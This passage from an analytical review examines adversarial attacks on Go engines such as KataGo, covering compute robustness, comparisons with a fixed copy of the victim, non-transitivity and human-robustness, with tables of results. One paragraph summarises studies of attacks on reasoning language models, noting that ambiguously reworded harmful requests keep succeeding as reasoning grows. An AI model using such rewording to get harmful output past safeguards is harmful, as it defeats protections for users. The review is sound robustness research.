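Comparing compute per move also leaves out preparation. An adversary may use very little during a game because it has already played a million games against the same opponent.

Tseng and colleagues define an engine's training-compute robustness at level p as the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats it in at least a fraction 1 − p of games, while using no more computation per move than the engine does. At the 50 percent level, the adversary has to win at least half its games. A copy of the engine can do that, so robustness at this level never exceeds the computation needed to train the engine, and it is zero if the attacker can copy the network's weights.

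Experiments can only give an upper limit on the compute needed to train an adversary, because a method that uses less might always exist. Using a newer estimate of KataGo's training compute, Tseng and colleagues put the cyclic adversary's training compute at 10 percent of its victim's, down from 14 percent in the earlier paper. For the attacks on ring-trained networks, the share ranges from 5 to 26 percent.

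The pass adversary took only about 0.1% as much compute to train as KataGo. But under the cap on computation per move, its wins with 600 visits give no limit for KataGo without search, because it computes far more than its victim on each move. The attack on the transformer gives no useful limit either, because its adversary took more compute to train than the engine did.

### The attack outlasts a copy of the victim

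More search improves KataGo's results against almost any opponent, so a fall in an attack's win rate alone doesn't show that search fixes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues compare the attack with a copy of the victim whose search budget stays fixed while the victim's grows. An attack meets this condition if its results against the victim fall more slowly than the copy's.

Treating the victim's search budget as a fairness condition comes from the definition of inference-compute robustness, the rate at which an engine's win rate against a given adversary rises as the engine computes more during play. For a class of adversaries, robustness is the lowest of these rates. An engine with high robustness can correct its own mistakes when it has time to search further.

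The paper plots each adversary's win rate against the victim's search visits, along with a curve for a fixed copy of the victim. The strongest adversaries stay above the copy's curve, so the victim needs more search to beat them than to beat the copy. By this measure, the victims are fairly robust against the gift and atari adversaries.

Comparing how quickly the two curves fall is safer than checking only whether the adversary stays above the copy's curve. A generally stronger engine would also stay above it, and the curve's height depends on the copy's budget. Elo points make the comparison simple, because a fixed copy loses exactly as many points relative to the victim as the victim gains from searching more. The adversary's loss comes from its win rates. For example, if its win rate falls from 91 percent to 5 percent, it goes from 402 points ahead to 511 behind, a loss of about 910.

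The table estimates both losses for attacks with published win rates at two budgets. The copy's losses are based on the 2022 network's ratings up to 4,096 visits. Beyond that, they assume 148 rating points per doubling of visits, the slowest rate measured for a KataGo network. The copy's losses are approximate for the other victims.

| Attack | Change in victim visits | Points lost by the adversary | Points lost by a fixed copy |
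|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, simulating the victim's search | 8 to 16 | 770 | 240 |
| Stall | 512 to 4,096 | 910 | 620 |
| Atari | 512 to 4,096 | 800 | 620 |
| Continuous | 4,096 to 65,536 | 280 | 590 |
| Big | 4,096 to 65,536 | 150 | 590 |
| Ninth-round | 4,096 to 65,536 | 120 | 590 |
| Retrained cyclic | 4,096 to 100,000 | 250 | 680 |
| Original cyclic | 4,096 to 1,000,000 | 360 | 1,170 |

As the victim searches more, the first three attacks lose effectiveness faster than an ordinary opponent would, and the other five lose it much more slowly. The result for those five doesn't depend on the victim gaining exactly 148 points per doubling. It would reverse for the continuous attack only if the victim gained fewer than about 70 points per doubling, and for the other four only at an even lower rate. The table omits ten million visits because the 1,024 search threads make the victim's gain too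 uncertain.

This test compares the victim only with itself, so it needs no human ratings, and an error in ELF OpenGo's estimated strength can't affect the result.

But an attack can fail the test unfairly, because the adversary's predictions get worse as the victim's budget grows, a problem that a fixed copy doesn't have. Passing is therefore stronger evidence than failing, although the pass attack failed even when its adversary simulated the victim's search in full. The test also needs enough games at high budgets, which take a lot of compute, and it can't rule out that some much larger budget would stop the attack. Wang and colleagues note that an engine with infinite search would never make a mistake.

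The evidence is thinner for the remaining cases. The attack on the transformer probably passes, because raising the victim's budget during training reduced the adversary's win rate only slightly. The success of the added stones fell sharply between 25 and 50 simulations, which suggests that they fail. Pelrine played too few games at known budgets to show how the win rate changes with budget, and the AlphaZero study's two win rates may not come from the same responder.

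Similar curves now exist for language models that reason before they answer, and as in Go, a success rate at one budget is a poor guide to the success rate at another. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured attack success on two OpenAI models while varying both the attacker's resources and the models' reasoning. The success rates of many attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned more, but attacks that reworded harmful requests into ambiguous ones kept working. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacking model's overall success rate on one test fell only from 19.4 to 17.6 percent when its target's reasoning setting was raised from low to high. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that more reasoning made 12 open models less robust when attackers had access to the intermediate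 reasoning.

### The adversary loses to players the victim beats

Wang and colleagues look for a condition called non-transitivity, in which a third player loses to the victim in ordinary games but beats the adversary.

One of Tseng and colleagues' results shows why a high win rate alone doesn't make a victory meaningful. At 4,096 visits, the final victim of their nine rounds of training loses 59 percent of its games to the ninth-round adversary. With equal search on both sides, it loses 66 percent to the 2022 KataGo network from which its training started. The 2022 network would look like the better attack if judged by win rate, but it wins because it is slightly stronger, not because it exploits a weakness.

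The condition is easy to test. A novice on Wang and colleagues' team beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and also beat the pass adversary with both colours. Luck is unlikely to explain such large margins.

The third player in the cycle can also be a program instead of a human. The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network had only 4 visits and an estimated rating of about 2,950. The December 2023 network is about 1,700 points stronger than the 2022 network at 4 visits, yet the gift adversary beats it 91 percent of the time at 512 visits.

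The other adversaries trained against defended networks, and the one trained against the transformer, have no published games against weak players. Most of them were derived from the original cyclic adversary and win in similar ways, so they are probably weak at ordinary Go too. The lack of such games matters more for the responder that beat AlphaZero, because nobody has described how it wins. No adversary played a game in the study with added stones, so the condition doesn't apply there.

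Pelrine passes the test because professionals would beat him and the engines beat professionals. But the test would work badly for a much stronger human. If Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo with the cyclic attack, his win would still be an exploit, but hardly any human could serve as the third player, and an engine that could beat him in ordinary play might lose to the same attack. Games in which the attacker gives the engine a large handicap, as Pelrine did, would then be better evidence.

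### An ordinary player would have avoided the mistake

Many people find these wins striking because KataGo loses in ways that a club player wouldn't. Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust in a given environment if an all-knowing observer could find no point at which a person of ordinary skill, given some of the system's decisions to make, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The person makes those decisions without hindsight. A win meets the condition if the victim's play fails this standard.

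Each part of the definition excludes something:

- The observer chooses when the person takes over. Otherwise the person would have to foresee the engine's blind spots or outplay it for the whole game.
- "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses.
- "Intentionally" excludes beginners who capture stones that are already dead and happen to save a group by doing so. They would stop making those moves as they improved, and the protection would disappear.
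- "Substantially better" means winning instead of losing. A stricter version could also count a gain of more than 5 points.
- The definition names an environment because some artificial opponents would make it impossible to satisfy. An all-powerful opponent could crush the engine and then resign as soon as it detected a human.

"Ordinary skill" comes from patent law, and the standard can be higher or lower. The definition could use laypeople, strong amateurs or world champions.

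The right decision is usually simple in the attacks on Tseng and colleagues' victims. The defender can beat a cyclic attack by capturing the weak group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. In the gift attack, the defender connects their stones instead of offering two of them, and in the atari attack, they play almost anywhere except on their own last liberty. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could make the right decision virtually every time.

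The condition that the victim fails where people would not comes closest to explaining why the wins matter outside Go. If a system fails only where people would fail too, replacing people with it creates no new weaknesses of this kind. The condition also applies at any search budget and doesn't require a rating for the victim.

However, the claim about amateurs is an expert's judgement. Nobody has published a test in which recruited players take over from KataGo at the critical moment. Such a test would be hard to run fairly, because asking players to take over would hint that something is wrong. The nearest evidence is from Lan and colleagues, who gave amateurs the easier task of comparing two moves.

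It is also less certain that an ordinary player would avoid the mistakes KataGo makes at the highest search budgets. Wang and colleagues found that the positions in which KataGo went wrong were more complex at ten million visits than at 1,600. An ordinary player would probably still save the ring in most of the more complex positions, because the idea is the same, but nobody has measured how often.

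The pass attack meets the condition only if the person knows the scoring rules. A club player used to human scoring might well pass too, but one who had read the Tromp-Taylor rules would capture the stray stones first.

Wins that exploit ordinary weaknesses can also meet the condition. Under a professional standard, the transformer's flying dagger loss to Ryan Li would count, because a professional who had studied the opening could have taken over and done better. The condition is impossible to judge for the AlphaZero replica without knowing how it lost.

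### Three claims that a win can support

Much of the disagreement about these attacks comes from treating three different claims as one.

The weakest claim is that the network has a flaw, and the victim's search budget doesn't matter for this claim. A win supports it if the victim makes a mistake that an ordinary player would avoid, or if the adversary loses to players the victim beats. The pass attack supports this claim very well, and Wang was making it when he called the attack a genuine exploit of the policy network. His critics were mostly rejecting a different claim, about KataGo with search.

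A second claim is that someone can beat the engine as people use it. Supporting this claim requires naming a search budget that people use and showing a good win rate at that budget. Calling the victim superhuman also requires a rating. The stall attack supports the claim for the final victim of the nine rounds at about 500 visits, the budget in KataGo's sample configuration, although 4,096 visits nearly stop it. Pelrine's single published win over KataGo at 100,000 visits only partly supports the claim because one win doesn't establish a win rate.

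The strongest claim is that no practical amount of search protects the engine. To support it, an attack's win rate must fall slowly as search increases and still be high at the largest budget users can practically run. The retrained cyclic attack on the May 2023 network shows why both conditions matter. Its win rate falls more slowly than a fixed copy's would, but it started at only 47 percent and is 17.5 percent at 100,000 visits, so more search does protect that network most of the time.

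How much search is practical depends on the user. At 200 visits per second, 65,536 visits take about five and a half minutes per move, which is already too slow for most games. The big attack still wins 56 percent of the time at that budget, so it supports the claim for someone with an ordinary graphics card. It doesn't support the claim for a tournament team that can search ten million positions, because nobody has tested the attack at that budget. The original cyclic attack supports the claim for both kinds of user, but only against the 2022 network.

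None of the three claims requires the victim to compute more than the adversary. Greater computation by the victim helps rule out the explanation that the adversary won by reading further ahead, but the adversary's losses to weaker players usually rule that out more convincingly.

The table applies the six conditions to every case. Two cases are split because their parts give different results. "Likely" means that the evidence points that way but does not include a direct test.

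| Case | Superhuman victim | Budget in real use | Victim computes more | Outlasts a fixed copy | Adversary loses to weaker players | Ordinary player avoids the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass attack, up to 8 visits | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes, knowing the rules |
| AlphaZero replica, 800 simulations | unclear | no | unclear | unclear | untested | unclear |
| Stones added to KataGo's board, up to 50 simulations | no | yes | no | likely not | no games | mostly |
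| Cyclic attack on the 2022 network, 4,096 visits or more | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pelrine's wins at 100,000 visits | yes | yes | yes, by positions examined | untested | yes | yes |
| Gift, atari and stall attacks, 512 visits | yes | yes | borderline | no | yes for gift, likely for the others | yes |
| Lasting attacks on ring-trained networks, 4,096 visits or more | yes | yes | yes | yes | likely | yes |
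| Attack on the transformer, 65,536 visits | borderline | yes | yes | likely | likely | yes |
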